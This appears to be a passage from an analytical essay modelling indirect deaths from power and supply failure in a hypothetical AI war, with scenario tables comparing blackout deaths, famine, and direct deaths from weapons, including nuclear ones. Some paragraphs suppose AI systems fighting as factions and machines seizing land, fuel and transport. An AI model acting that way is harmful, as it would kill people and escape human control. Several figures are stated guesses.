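The death rate, based on measured blackouts, is ten per million person-days, with a range of four to 17. The number of people who starve is an assumption that depends partly on how willing the factions are to spare people. It would be lower if a faction left grain trains and waterworks alone, and higher if one seized all the diesel. None of the cases includes nuclear winter.

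| | Strikes repaired within weeks | A year of contested repair in one large country | Worldwide loss of industry for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 50 million | 340 million | 8.2 billion |
| Time each lacks power | 20 days | Half the year | Two years |
| Person-days without power | 1 billion | 62 billion | 6 trillion |
| Deaths from lost services | 10,000 | 620,000 | 60 million |
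| Share who starve | None | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths from starvation | None | 3.4 million | 820 million |
| Total indirect deaths | 10,000 | 4 million | 880 million |
| Direct deaths needed to equal them | 10,000 | 4 million | 880 million |
| Input that matters most | Fuel for hospitals and waterworks | Share of people who get no food | Share of people who get no food |

### Strikes repaired within weeks

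In the shortest case, the range of death rates gives 4,000 to 17,000 indirect deaths. Weapons could easily kill more people than that. The estimate of violent deaths in Gaza up to January 2025 is more than seven times the 10,000 in the table. Infrastructure failure would cause most of the deaths only if the factions rarely hit densely populated areas.

Fuel deliveries matter most because a 20-day outage outlasts most diesel stocks. At the made-up death rates for the invented city of one million, an outage of that length kills 580 people if no fuel arrives and 40 if tankers come from day 3. For 50 million people, the totals are 29,000 and 2,000. The exact numbers mean little, but the difference between them is more than 14-fold, compared with fourfold between the lowest and highest blackout rates.

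### A year of contested repair in one large country

The second case has the population of the United States and assumes that each repair takes as long as the wait for the next strike, so people lack electricity half the time. That would be worse than anything Ukraine has experienced nationwide. The case also assumes that 1 percent of people starve, which brings the total to 1.2 percent of the population, about the annual rate in the International Rescue Committee's disputed estimate for Congo.

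Raising the blackout rate from 4 to 17 increases the total only from 3.6 million to 4.5 million. The share of people who starve has a far greater effect. The total would be 620,000 if nobody starved and nearly 35 million if 10 percent did. The United States normally has enough stored grain for everyone, so the outcome would depend on whether trains and lorries could deliver it.

Faster repairs would save lives mainly by restoring deliveries. If AI labour cut the time without power from half the year to a third of it, deaths from lost services would fall by only about 200,000. If the repairs also covered the railways' signals and fuel depots, they could save millions of lives.

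Direct deaths would have to reach 4 million to equal the indirect deaths. Few conventional wars have killed that many people in one country in a year, but a small fraction of a large nuclear arsenal could. Xia and colleagues' scenarios imply about 80,000 to 510,000 direct deaths per weapon, depending on the war, so roughly 8 to 50 weapons would be enough.

### A worldwide loss of industry

In the third case, the war stops industry everywhere for two years. Moersdorf and colleagues' model suggests that harvests would fall by a third to a half once fertiliser and fuel ran out. The estimate in the table is based on 10 percent of people starving, about twice the share that Xia and colleagues calculated would go unfed if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal. The 10 percent figure is a guess. Using 1 percent instead gives 140 million indirect deaths, and using 30 percent gives 2.5 billion.

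In this case, unlike the other two, the factions also need industry. If the whole world lost its power stations and factories, most data centres would stop, and so would the AI systems fighting the war. People could then begin repairs without coming under attack. The outage would last for years only if the destruction was too great to repair quickly, or if some factions kept their own power and went on fighting while everyone else had none. In the latter case, the share of people who starved would depend heavily on how much land, fuel and transport the machines took.

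Weapons would have to kill 880 million people to match the indirect deaths. That is more than twice the direct toll of the largest nuclear war in Xia and colleagues' study, but a pandemic that killed 11 percent of humanity would kill that many. If the weapons killed people before the famine began, fewer people would be left to starve, and direct and indirect deaths would be equal at about 795 million each.

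### How the share changes with direct deaths

The next table holds indirect deaths fixed in each case and varies the number of people killed by weapons. Each cell gives the share of deaths that are indirect.

| Direct deaths | Strikes repaired within weeks | A year of contested repair | Worldwide loss of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 million | 1% | 80% | 99.9% |
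| 100 million | Under 0.1% | 4% | 90% |

The share of deaths from infrastructure failure falls from at least half to 4 percent or less in each of the first two columns. A claim that infrastructure failure would cause most deaths in an AI war therefore means little without estimates of how long the outage would last and how many people the weapons would kill.

Some combinations in the table are much less likely than others. A war that killed 100 million people directly would probably have destroyed many cities, along with the power stations and railways that served them, so its indirect deaths would be far higher than in the first two columns. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that expected losses in different areas can be added only if each estimate allows for what is happening in the others. The blackout rate comes from places that had working ambulances, outside help and no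 air raids, so it is probably too low for any of these wars.
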